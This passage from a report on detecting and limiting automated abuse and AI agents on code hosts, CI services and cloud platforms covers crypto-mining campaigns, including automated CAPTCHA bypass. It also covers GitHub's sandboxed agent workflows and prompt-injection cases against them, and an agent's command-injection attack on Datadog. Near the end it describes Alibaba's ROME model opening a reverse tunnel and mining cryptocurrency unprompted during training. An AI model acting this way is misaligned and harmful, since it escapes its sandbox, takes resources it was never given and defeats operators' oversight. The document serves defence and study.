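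Bad labels affect both training and testing. A detector trained on them learns to treat some agents' work as human. If it correctly flags an unsigned commit by an agent, the researchers count that as a false positive. Some of the 160,000 false positives in Horikawa and colleagues' test may therefore have been correct. Nobody knows how many, and the researchers say they can't tell which way the labeling errors bias their results. Commits from before coding agents existed would give cleaner labels, but they would also teach the detector to treat modern human habits as signs of an agent.

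### From a score to a decision

These detectors could help a maintainer decide what to read first, but they are poor grounds for punishing anyone. A maintainer who reviewed the 1% of commits that the measurement-based detector rated most suspicious would find that 32% of them were written by agents, and would uncover about 5% of the agents' work. A host that suspended accounts on this basis would mostly suspend people for writing long commit messages. In the European Union, the host would also have to give them that reason for the suspension.

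Closer inspection doesn't always reveal whether an agent wrote something either. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code as they typed, and the public record isn't enough to determine who was right.

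GitHub's terms don't require contributors to disclose their use of agents, so even proof that an agent wrote the change would not have shown a breach. Proof would matter mainly to projects that ban agents or require contributors to declare them. Horikawa and colleagues advise such projects to require a declaration and have CI check for it. The check would catch contributors who forget the declaration, but not those who lie.

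All the methods for finding AI agents can at best identify authorship, not autonomy or harm. A perfect authorship detector would have flagged Kai Gritun's accepted changes, which were improvements, just as readily as the malware in the myNetwork pull request. To find the malware, a host has to examine what the code does.

### What the platforms can see privately

According to He and colleagues, StarScout's evidence alone is not enough to justify removing a repository or account. Removal would usually require private information, such as network addresses. GitHub holds that information. For example, if fifty accounts star the same project within an hour, GitHub may be able to see that all fifty signed up from the same address, which outsiders cannot see.

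GitHub has published little about which of these signals it uses or how accurate they are. It probably considers the network address, because an agent in AISI's tests had to use anonymity services to get past its sign-up checks. GitHub also seems to discount suspicious stars when it ranks projects, since He et al. found that only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns had reached its Trending page. The true number is probably higher than 78, because their records of the page covered only five programming languages.

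Private signals are probably better for linking accounts than for distinguishing an agent from its operator. An agent on a developer's laptop uses the same network address, the same access token and often the same software as the developer. Ghaleb mentions research that identifies coding agents from patterns in their encrypted network traffic, but a code host sees only the traffic that reaches its own servers, and much of an agent's traffic goes to the model's supplier. The supplier may have a far better record. Codex, for example, keeps a detailed log of its prompts and actions and links to it from the pull request, but Robbes and colleagues found that only people with access to that log on OpenAI's servers can open the link.

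## How was free CI compute abused, and what reduced the abuse?

CI providers have already dealt with one long period of automated abuse, by cryptocurrency miners. Mining means running calculations that earn new coins in some digital currencies. On an ordinary processor, the coins are often worth less than the computing time, so mining is most profitable when someone else pays for the machine. CI services run whatever code a repository contains, and in 2020 many did so for free.

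### Why miners wanted CI jobs

The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to LayerCI, a small CI provider that miners were targeting. LayerCI described a GitHub account called "testronan", which committed every hour to what looked like a beginner's web project. Each commit triggered builds on four other CI services, and the builds mined a currency called WebDollar. At WebDollar's peak price, this earned $77 a month. Another account ran its miner inside a web browser, because browser tests are a common CI workload. Each copy earned $2.50 a month, but LayerCI estimated that 60 copies would match a full-time wage in Vietnam, where the account's owner seemed to live.

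Miners multiplied these small sums by opening many accounts. Within a few hours in September 2020, one group opened 11 GitHub accounts and 56 accounts on Docker Hub, a service that builds and stores packaged software. Aqua Security's *Massive Cryptomining Campaign Abusing GitHub, Docker Hub, Travis CI & Circle CI* reports about 30,000 mining sessions in three days. Aqua Security later reported that the services blocked the group, but it returned and set up 92 Bitbucket repositories and 92 Docker Hub registries in four days.

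Miners could also use other people's projects by copying a project, adding mining code and opening a pull request. The original project's CI would then run the code before a maintainer had reviewed it. Attackers had been abusing GitHub Actions since autumn 2020, according to Slashdot's *GitHub is Investigating Crypto-mining Campaign Abusing Its Server Infrastructure*. Maintainers risked losing their own accounts because GitHub could penalize the project where the mining ran.

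### How the providers responded

In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), Travis CI blamed cryptocurrency miners and people running Tor relays for tying up its build queues. From 2 November 2020, it gave users who built only public projects a one-time allotment of credits, worth about 1,000 minutes on Linux. Once they had used it up, they had to pay or request more credits, and Travis CI would consider each request individually.

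Microsoft stopped giving open-source projects free compute time on Azure Pipelines in February 2021 and sent them to GitHub Actions, according to The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*. That left GitHub to deal with more of the abuse, which it said it had already spent thousands of hours fighting.

In April 2021 GitHub made two changes to deal with cryptocurrency mining through pull requests. It began to penalise the account that held the altered copy of a project rather than the project that received the pull request. It also stopped running Actions on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access approved it. Each approval covered only the current commit, so an attacker couldn't get harmless code approved and then run a miner under the same approval.

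GitLab had cut its free plan to 400 CI minutes a month, but abuse still delayed jobs for about eight hours on 3 March 2021, according to GitLab's *The shared_runner_queues SLI of the ci-runners service* (2021). From 17 May, GitLab (2021) required new free users, but not existing or paying ones, to enter a valid credit or debit card before using GitLab's own runners. It checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation that it never collected. In July, GitLab also limited new public projects to 50,000 minutes.

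Docker closed about 10,000 accounts for mining cryptocurrency by the end of April 2021, but about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. It ended automated builds on its free plan on 18 June, though it promised to keep supporting projects in its open-source programme (Docker, 2021).

### How much mining there was

A mining program needs a wallet to receive the coins and the address of a mining pool, a server that shares out work among many miners. Both are hard to disguise, so in *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched GitHub repositories and CI logs for them. They found 1,974 cases of mining between 2014 and 2021, involving 607 GitHub accounts and 11 mainstream CI platforms, and estimated the miners' income at more than $20,000 a month. Some of the mining lasted as long as 33 months.

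This is probably an undercount, because miners had begun to hide these clues. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), written for the security company Sysdig, describes the best-known example, a campaign called PURPLEURCHIN. Its miners connected to the group's own relay server, which passed their work to the pools and kept the wallet addresses out of the CI logs. Morin found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on the hosting service Heroku and 900 on Buddy, a CI service.

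PURPLEURCHIN automated the sign-up process. Its software picked a VPN server at random so that accounts came from different network addresses. It then moved the mouse and typed in a real browser, and it ran its own mail server to receive the confirmation messages. It could also solve audio CAPTCHAs with speech recognition. Once it had a GitHub account, it created a repository and a workflow that started more than 30 copies of a cryptocurrency miner.

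Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* traced more than 130,000 accounts across various services to the same group. At its peak in November 2022, the month after Morin's report, the group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. GitHub's CAPTCHA asked new users to pick out a spiral galaxy from several pictures. The group's program measured how lopsided the distribution of red was in each picture and chose the one with the lowest value.

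### When a throwaway account pays

Morin estimated that PURPLEURCHIN would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing time. GitHub would lose about $750 for every dollar the miner gained. Morin priced the time at what GitHub charges paying customers, which is presumably more than it costs GitHub. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that price, GitHub would lose about $75 for every dollar the miner gained.

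Netlify, a web-hosting company, found a similar imbalance in a campaign it observed in late 2024. The group's wallets had received about $6,500 since 2021, while the campaign was using perhaps $20,000 to $30,000 of computing a month when active. The group had signed up with about 3,200 email addresses, which were variations on 46.

The provider's loss makes no difference to the miner, who only has to earn more from an account than it costs to open another. Abuse therefore pays while

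*v*(1 − *s*) × min(*Q*, *T*) > *c*

where *v* is what a minute of CI time earns, *s* is the share of those earnings lost if the provider slows the job, *Q* is the free quota in minutes, *T* is the number of minutes the account would use before a ban, and *c* is the cost of a new account.

Morin estimated that each free GitHub account cost $15 a month. At that rate, $103,000 pays for about 6,900 accounts, and $137 divided among them is 2 cents each. The free quota was 2,000 minutes, so *v* was about a thousandth of a cent per minute. The table shows how each defence would change the 2 cents. The 400 minutes are GitLab's quota, but the slowdown, the time of the ban and the price of a card are illustrative.

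| Defence | Earned per account | Cost the account must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 2,000 minutes used | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Quota cut to 400 minutes | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Job slowed so that 90% of earnings are lost | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Ban after 200 minutes of use | 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Card check that adds 50 cents to the cost | 2 cents | Already at least 50 cents |

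A smaller quota, a slowdown and a faster ban all reduce what a miner earns from each account. But if software can open accounts for almost nothing, the miner can just open more. With 400 minutes instead of 2,000, PURPLEURCHIN would have needed five times as many accounts to earn the same amount. A card check is more effective against this kind of miner because it raises the price of every account, in the example to 25 times what the account earns.

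That depends on the provider limiting how many accounts can share a card. If one $5 stolen card number worked for a thousand accounts, it would add only half a cent to the cost of each. When a service lets customers run up a bill, cards also create a risk that the bill goes unpaid. Unit 42 found PURPLEURCHIN accounts with unpaid balances, one of them $190, and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards. At Morin's ratio, $190 of computing would earn a miner about 25 cents, more than ten times what a free account earned. GitLab's check avoided this risk because it gave access only to free minutes.

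A ban saves compute only if it comes quickly. Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin* described miners who ran 20 jobs at once on GitHub, each for up to six hours. At that rate, a 2,000-minute quota would run out in 100 minutes, so a detector that took two hours would be too late. Where public projects have no quota, a ban is the main limit on how much compute a miner can use. Some miners tried to delay a ban by limiting their processor use. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* examined one that kept it to 70%.

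Li and colleagues designed Cijitter, which slows CI jobs without requiring the provider to be certain that a job is mining. It adds short delays, which disrupt mining much more than testing because miners must complete a series of tasks under time limits, while a software test that finishes slightly late is still useful. In their trials, Cijitter made mining unprofitable, and 94.3% of ordinary CI jobs took less than 10% longer.

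The right defence also depends on the miner. LayerCI's "testronan" earned $77 a month through one GitHub account, almost 4,000 times PURPLEURCHIN's 2 cents, so a 50-cent card would not have deterred its owner, but a quota would have cut that income sharply. Prices explain part of the gap, since LayerCI used WebDollar's peak price and PURPLEURCHIN mined obscure coins worth very little. Morin found PURPLEURCHIN's returns so poor that the campaign might have been a trial run for something more lucrative, or a decoy. But small returns can be enough, and the Cloud Security Alliance says such mining appeals to attackers in Indonesia because the cost of living there is low.

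### What worked, and who paid for it

GitHub's approval step addressed mining through pull requests from strangers, but not mining by people in their own repositories. Trend Micro found more than a thousand repositories used this way in 2022, and PURPLEURCHIN used the same method.

There is less evidence about the other measures. Travis CI said it was confident that its changes had brought the abuse under control, but gave no figures. GitLab called its card check imperfect and did not expect ever to solve the problem completely. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency* explains that the company keeps many details of its controls confidential to avoid helping abusers, which also prevents outsiders from judging them. The best sign of success is that GitHub and GitLab still offer free CI. Smaller providers, with less money to spend on detection, were more likely to withdraw it.

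Some of the mining moved elsewhere. The group that Aqua Security followed added Bitbucket after GitHub blocked it, and Unit 42 thought PURPLEURCHIN had probably chosen GitHub because it was easier to open accounts there. An engineer at CodeShip, another CI service, told The Record that miners sometimes paid for the cheapest plans, which cost less than renting the same machines from a cloud provider. TechRadar's *Public DevOps tools targeted by criminals to steal crypto* describes a group that installed miners on victims' own machines through developer tools that the companies ran themselves.

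LayerCI argued in 2021 that free computing would survive only if cryptocurrencies stopped rewarding computation. Ethereum, the second-largest, stopped in September 2022. This did not stop PURPLEURCHIN, which mined smaller currencies designed to be mined on ordinary processors and had its busiest month two months later.

Legitimate users lost time as well as free minutes. In *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench*, Geerling describes running out of credits before seeing the announcement of the new pricing. Geerling had used Travis CI for more than 200 open-source projects and expected the move to GitHub Actions to take about four weeks of the time available for unpaid work. The developers of pip, Python's standard package installer, faced the same limit. In *Changes in Travis CI pricing model, turn it off?*, pradyunsg suggested leaving Travis CI completely.

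Newcomers lost the most access at freedesktop.org, which hosts many of the projects behind Linux desktops. Miners tried to use its runners in June 2022 and compromised all of them on 12 March 2023. *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2* (2023) announced that only project members could start CI jobs. Anyone else would need a member to start jobs for them, and people with unrelated personal projects would have to supply their own runners. GitLab's card check also shut out people who had no card, unless they could supply a runner or persuade the sales team to help.

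Miners were only partly to blame for these losses. Geerling points out that Travis CI had changed owners in 2019 and laid off many of its engineers. The company may have wanted to cut its spending anyway. An earlier proposal at GitLab to end free minutes mentioned only the cost of free users, not mining.

### What changes when the job is an AI agent

Agents can get past obstacles that would stop a script, as Claude Mythos 5 did with PyPI's sign-up checks. But PURPLEURCHIN opened several accounts a minute without an agent. A miner who spent more than 2 cents on model use to open each account would lose money at PURPLEURCHIN's rates. The miner would do better to have an agent write the sign-up script once and repair it whenever the form changes. Agents therefore reduce *c* most for people who couldn't have written PURPLEURCHIN's software themselves.

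An agent's job is harder to recognise than a miner's. It has no wallet or pool for a method like Li and colleagues' to find. Cijitter would have little effect on it, because a delay of a few minutes usually does the job no harm. An agent misusing a runner may install packages, run tests and call a model for hours, just as one fixing the project's bugs would. GitHub's terms require the work to relate to the project, but a detector can't easily check that from processor load. Quotas avoid this problem because they limit every job whatever its purpose, but that includes the agents developers run for good reasons.

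Free processor time is less useful to most agents than to a miner, since the heaviest computing happens on the model supplier's machines. Runners are still attractive because they can send traffic from an address that doesn't lead back to the operator, and they may hold secrets, such as cloud passwords, that a project stores for its CI jobs. People were already misusing runners for purposes other than mining before agents arrived. GitLab's definition of CI abuse includes scraping (copying web pages in bulk) and attacks that flood other sites with traffic. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes people who use GitHub Actions to make constant trivial updates so that their repositories rank higher when users sort search results by date.

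The largest recent campaigns tried to steal secrets. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) tracked one from 15 September for the security company Wiz. The attacker used stolen access tokens to add a workflow to every repository the tokens could reach. The workflow tried to print the project's secrets in its log, and the attacker's tool then downloaded the log and deleted the record of the run seconds later. McCarthy and Ramati found more than 13,500 branches that the tool had planted from more than 850 accounts. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that more than 500 accounts had been planting similar workflows since 7 October.

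These attacks get round most of the defences against mining. The accounts are stolen, so a card check at sign-up does not stop them, and a job that lasts seconds will not exhaust a quota. A single cloud password can also be worth far more than 2 cents. According to McCarthy and Ramati, a new GitHub control blocked the Gheist attack in public repositories. The attack still succeeded in some private repositories and company workspaces. By 24 October about two-thirds of the accounts were no longer available on GitHub, probably because GitHub had acted on Wiz's reports.

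In November TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* described a campaign in which 4,837 stolen accounts opened pull requests across 61,764 repositories. Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran in more than 1,800 of them. These counts don't separate agents from scripts, and a script could have done all of this. The attack failed in about 97% of the repositories it targeted, but the attacker lost almost nothing with each failure because the accounts were stolen and the pull requests were automated.

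## How do platforms limit the agents they allow?

A platform can limit what an agent does without knowing that it is an agent. A read-only token doesn't let its holder change a repository, whether the holder is a person, a script or an AI model. GitHub builds such limits into its own product for running agents, into its API and into the settings it gives maintainers.

### One request through GitHub Agentic Workflows

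GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project run an AI agent inside a CI job to sort bug reports, investigate failed tests or propose fixes. GitHub released it on free and paid plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. They worried mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a bug report or web page and the model follows them. In an ordinary Actions job, every program can reach the same files, passwords and network, so an agent following hidden instructions could find a token and post it publicly.

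Suppose the maintainers of the date-handling library want an agent to draft fixes for reported bugs. One of them writes a text file with settings at the top and plain English instructions below. The settings state when the agent runs, which websites it may contact and what changes it may request. A compiler turns the file into a normal Actions workflow and, by default, rejects settings that would let the agent write to the repository directly.

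A project member then reports that the library gets leap years wrong, which starts the workflow. As GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes, the first job checks whether this person may trigger the workflow and cleans the report's text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites. In public repositories, a filter also keeps the agent from seeing posts by people outside the project.

The agent starts in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner, with a token that can only read from GitHub. It can edit its own copy of the code and run the tests, but it can contact only the listed websites and holds no passwords. The key for its AI model stays in a separate container, which forwards the agent's requests to the model. By default, the agent can run for up to 20 minutes.

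When the agent has a fix, it can only save the proposed change with a request to open a pull request, and then its job ends. A second job, which can't write to the repository either, has another AI agent check the saved material for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. If this agent finds a threat or the check breaks down, the workflow stops.

Otherwise a third job, which does have write permission, opens the pull request. It makes only the kinds of changes that the maintainers listed, and by default it opens one pull request per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. Maintainers can make this job wait for a reviewer's approval. They then review the fix like any other pull request.

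An attacker who took complete control of the first agent would therefore still have to get a malicious change past the second agent and a maintainer. The second agent is the weaker obstacle, because a trick that works on the first may well work on it too. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that both agents run on the same AI engine unless the maintainers choose another for the second.

### Which configurations the protections do not cover

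Whoever writes the workflow can remove or bypass most of these protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they depend on how each workflow is configured. The main choices that weaken them are:

| The author's choice | What the project loses |
|---|---|
| Give the agent direct write permission | The separate writing job and its limits |
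| Add a custom job that writes | Some of the checks on what the agent produces |
| Pass a password to one of the agent's tools | Some of the separation between the agent and secrets |
| Turn off the sandbox or firewall | Limits on files or websites |
| Turn off threat detection | The second agent's check |
| Let the agent read posts by anyone | The filter on strangers' text |
| Allow automatic merging | A maintainer's review, unless another rule requires it |

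A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, so its author must turn off the filter for text that an attacker controls. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes how Noma Labs used a single bug report to make a misconfigured workflow read a private repository and publish its contents. That workflow had private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, a combination that GitHub warns makes an agent dangerous.

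Projects can also run agents on GitHub without this product. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper counted more than 10,000 public workflows that used Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude Code in an ordinary Actions job. Maintainers of those workflows have to set up comparable protections themselves.

On 7 October, GitHub released a sandbox for Copilot on developers' own computers (GitHub, 2026). It restricts the files, networks and credentials that Copilot's commands can reach, and a company can stop its developers from loosening the restrictions. The sandbox protects an operator from their own agent, but an operator who wants to attack someone else can use an agent without one.

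### Budgets and rate limits

According to GitHub's *Billing*, a project pays for an agentic workflow through CI minutes and AI model charges. GitHub counts the model charges in credits worth one cent each. By default, a run stops at 1,000 credits ($10), and a workflow that has used 5,000 credits in 24 hours skips the agent.

These defaults are generous. In a sample report on GitHub's product page, five runs of a workflow that sorts bug reports cost about 31 cents each, and a cap stopped a sixth at $1.01. Under the default cap, the sixth run could have cost almost ten times as much. Maintainers who want to stop a runaway agent early therefore need to set a lower cap.

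Budgets may not stop an agent from overspending. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), individual users' spending limits don't apply when an organisation pays for the model directly, because GitHub doesn't attribute the cost to any user. Kruczek notes in a newsletter series on Copilot that administrators' budgets only send a notification unless someone switches on a hard stop.

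Agents that start other agents could use up a budget quickly. If each new agent started three more, the third round alone would add 27. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a default limit of one assignment to another agent per run. Posts that a workflow makes through GitHub's built-in bot account also don't start further workflows, which prevents endless loops. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* warns that a workflow can lose this protection if it uses a personal or app token instead.

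A project may run out of reviewers' time before it runs out of money. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, advises maintainers to match the agent's output to the time they have for review. Some maintainers who found the default pace too fast made the agent run less often instead of turning it off.

GitHub also limits every account's use of its API, whether or not an agent is involved. A user can generally make 5,000 requests an hour, and GitHub counts requests from all the user's personal tokens together, so ten agents on one account share one allowance. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* also lists a general limit of 80 new items a minute and 500 an hour, which includes anything the user posts through the website.

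These limits protect GitHub's servers better than they protect maintainers. At 500 items an hour, an account could post 12,000 a day, far more than the roughly seven pull requests a day that Kai Gritun sent. The limits also do little against an attacker with many accounts. The stolen accounts in November's campaign reached an average of about 13 repositories each, so an hourly limit of 500 would hardly have slowed them.

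### What maintainers can restrict

Maintainers already had some protection before 2026. CI jobs from first-time contributors needed approval, which protected the runners but not reviewers' time. Maintainers could also limit who interacted with a project, but only temporarily.

GitHub added lasting controls in 2026. On 13 February, it let maintainers turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access. On 17 June, it let maintainers cap how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once. On 29 June, it let them allow only collaborators to open new issues, such as bug reports and feature requests.

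The cap on open pull requests shuts out the fewest people. If a project sets it at three, a contributor with three open pull requests has to wait until someone merges or closes one before opening another. An agent's pull requests count towards the user's cap, so the control works even if GitHub can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access.

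The cap is also easy to work around. Draft pull requests don't count towards it, and an operator can open a second account. Each rejection frees a place, so an agent can send another bad change as soon as a maintainer closes the last one.

There is little evidence of how well these controls work. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, said the cap had helped the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a package installer, said it kept outside contributions at a level the project could handle. But GitHub gives no before-and-after figures for the number of pull requests, maintainers' review time or the number of newcomers.

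GitHub reports that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. This shows that maintainers have more work, but it counts only the changes they accepted, not the unwanted ones. A fall in pull requests after a project adopts the cap wouldn't prove that the cap worked, because driving away beginners would also reduce pull requests. A better test would compare how many first-time contributors got a change accepted, and how long they waited for a review, before and after the cap.

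A cap would have barely affected Kai Gritun, which sent most projects only one pull request. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring controls on people who send changes to hundreds of projects. It also plans to let contributors bypass the cap automatically if, for example, their account is old enough or the project has already merged one of their changes. Kai Gritun would have met the merged-change condition in every project that accepted its work, and a stolen account may meet both conditions.

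### Bans, disclosure rules and vouching

Some projects refuse AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because the legal status of AI output was unclear and its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code. Other projects accept AI-written work if the contributor discloses the AI's role and takes responsibility for the result.

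Maintainers can't enforce either kind of rule reliably, since even the better detectors in Horikawa and colleagues' tests were wrong about most of the commits they flagged. The rules are still useful because honest contributors will follow them and maintainers can close obvious violations without debating the code. Closing a violation may not end the argument, as matplotlib's maintainer found when an agent responded with a hostile blog post.

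Vouching lets a project screen contributors without determining who wrote the code. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project using it keeps a list of contributors its members have vouched for and can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. The project can also list people to exclude and use the lists of other projects it trusts.

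Vouching resembles SybilRank, which spreads trust outwards from accounts that staff have checked, and it has a similar weakness. One careless decision can admit an attacker, and the mistake spreads if projects share their lists. Fedora's reviewers, who took an agent for an eager newcomer, might well have vouched for it. Vouching also doesn't help if someone steals a trusted contributor's account.

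How much a vouching requirement burdens beginners depends on how easily they can get someone to vouch for them. In a friendly project, a short introduction may be enough. But if the project also lets only collaborators open new issues, a beginner may have nowhere to post that introduction.

### Screening changes automatically

Datadog, one of hackerbot-claw's targets, uses AI to screen the nearly 10,000 pull requests it receives each week, most of them from its own staff. Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog describe the system, BewAIre, which collects each change with some context. A language model then classifies the change as benign or malicious and generates an explanation. Datadog's security team investigates the changes flagged as malicious. At this volume, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms a week.

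BewAIre detected hackerbot-claw on 27 February, after the attacker's code had run. The agent had hidden a command in a file name, and one of Datadog's CI workflows inserted file names into a script without checking them. The agent opened its pull request at 5:26:25. The command ran 17 seconds later and failed, and BewAIre's alert arrived 16 seconds after that. The agent tried again 18 minutes later, before anyone had fixed the workflow, and this time the command worked.

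The agent's second attempt gave it enough access to add a harmless commit on a new branch. It couldn't change the main branch or published versions, because Datadog requires pull requests for changes to the main branch and restricts who can alter version tags. The workflow's token couldn't approve pull requests, and the agent couldn't access any important secrets. BewAIre alerted the security team, but these permission limits contained the damage.

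To stop such an attack, screening would have to finish before CI starts. That would delay every legitimate contributor's tests, though by well under a minute if the check were as fast as BewAIre's. The system would also have to block changes automatically, so each false positive would hold up a contributor's work until a person intervened.

Later that morning, the agent tried prompt injection on another Datadog project, where Claude sorts incoming bug reports. Claude recognised both attempts and ignored them. Hamsen and colleagues still advise against relying on the model. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of tricking Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. They recommend giving the model only the tools it needs, keeping secrets out of its reach and checking its output before another program uses it.

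### Who does the work

Critics object that GitHub's new settings keep beginners out. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* quotes a developer who called February's pull request controls "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and said they would "gatekeep new members". The developer wanted GitHub to detect pull requests by agents and let projects block only those. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outside contributions and had been asking for such controls for years.

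Visual Studio Magazine found no direct reply from GitHub's staff to this criticism. More generally, GitHub says that the settings are optional and that different projects need different ones. For example, a public copy of code that people develop elsewhere doesn't need pull requests, while maintainers preparing a release may want to pause them. GitHub has also said it may let maintainers exempt anyone they have assigned to an issue, which would give beginners a way to contribute.

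This is a good defence of offering the settings, and the critic's alternative depends on detectors that don't yet work well enough. But optional settings leave unpaid maintainers to choose the limits, keep the lists of exempt contributors and deal with the people they turn away. Most volunteer projects lack a security team like Datadog's to investigate alerts. GitHub can also see when one account sends changes to a hundred projects, while maintainers mainly see what happens in their own.

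## Can cloud providers notice and stop an agent on their machines?

A cloud provider can switch off any machine it rents out, whatever is running on it. Working out which machine to switch off is harder, because providers generally promise customers not to look inside. They rely instead on telemetry (measurements their systems collect automatically) and reports from other people.

### What a provider can see from outside

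Most rented machines are virtual. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server's processor, memory and network among several of them. The provider controls the hypervisor, so it can measure how much each virtual machine uses without opening any files. It can also record the two addresses, the time and the amount of data for each network connection. If a virtual machine looks up website names through the provider's service, the provider can log those names too.

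| Signal | What might set off an alert | Usual first response | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | Contact with a mining pool, or attempts to reach thousands of machines in turn | Warn the customer or isolate the machine | An authorised penetration test |
| Processor and GPU use | Days at full load on an account that was nearly idle | Compare with other signals | Training a model |
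| Billing | Spending far above the account's usual level | Contact the customer or block new machines | A product launch |
| Control-panel actions | A new administrator, or machines in an unfamiliar region | Ask for a fresh login or suspend the key | A new employee |
| Leaked keys | A working key in a public repository | Restrict the key and tell its owner | None, though nobody may have used it yet |
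| Abuse reports | A victim's complaint about an address | Forward it and ask for an explanation | A mistake in the address or time |

Suppose a thief steals the cloud key from the date-handling project and gives it to an agent, which starts 20 machines with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. At $30 an hour each, the machines cost the operator $600 an hour. Billing figures often lag by several hours, so if a spending alarm went off eight hours later, charges would already total $4,800. The log of control-panel actions would show the 20 machines within minutes. But if the agent rented one small machine for $10 a month and used it to guess passwords, neither the bill nor the processor load would look unusual. The provider would have to notice the machine's connections or wait for a victim to complain.

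Code hosts and cloud providers already cooperate on leaked keys. GitHub searches public repositories for text in the format of a provider's keys and reports matches to that provider. Amazon can then block the actions a thief would most want, such as starting new machines, while the key's owner keeps some access. The response needs to be fast because agents can find exposed credentials too, as OpenAI's did before breaking into Hugging Face.

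Abuse reports can reveal things that telemetry can't, such as the wording of a phishing email, but they are slow. A victim has to notice the attack, find out which provider owns the IP address and report accurately when it happened. The provider needs the time because it may have given the same address to several customers that week.

None of these signals shows that an agent is responsible. An agent that uses a supplier's model contacts that supplier repeatedly, but so does any customer's chatbot. If the operator runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, the machine looks like one running any other AI service.

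### From an alert to a closed account

The provider can isolate a machine by blocking its network connections while leaving it running. This stops most agents that depend on a supplier's model, since they can't reach the model to choose their next step. An agent with an open-weight model on the same machine could keep working, but it couldn't reach anyone else's systems. Isolation also preserves the machine's disk and memory for investigators, while deleting the machine would destroy both.

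After a provider shuts down an agent's machine, an agent that holds the account's key can start another a minute later, so the provider usually has to suspend the key as well. If the agent has created more keys or administrators, the provider may need to suspend the whole account. Closing the account permanently makes sense mainly when the customer is the attacker, since a customer whose key was stolen needs the account back.

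Customers often have to turn on and pay for the more advanced detection themselves, and the alerts go to them. Amazon's GuardDuty, which looks for suspicious patterns in network and account logs, works this way. It suits a company that wants to detect thieves or its own agents exceeding their instructions. An operator using an agent to attack others will leave it off or ignore its alerts. The provider can then rely only on its own monitoring and other people's complaints to catch that operator.

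Providers are also wary of stopping a customer by mistake, because one account may run a shop's payments or a hospital's appointments. When a complaint is ambiguous, they tend to ask the customer first. Amazon, for example, usually asks for a reply within 24 hours. That gives a business a reasonable amount of time to find out who hijacked its web server, but agents can do a lot in a day. The agents OpenAI was testing took about that long to go from running code on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access.

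### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

Firewall alerts exposed an agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that owns Alibaba Cloud. A joint team there was training ROME, an AI model for multi-step tasks such as programming, and described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. ROME attempted its tasks in sandboxes, where it could use tools and run code. The software managing the sandboxes could limit each one's network access separately.

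Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs contained the tool calls that had led to the connections.

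In one case, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel starts from the inside but lets whoever is at the other end send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training. It hadn't been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

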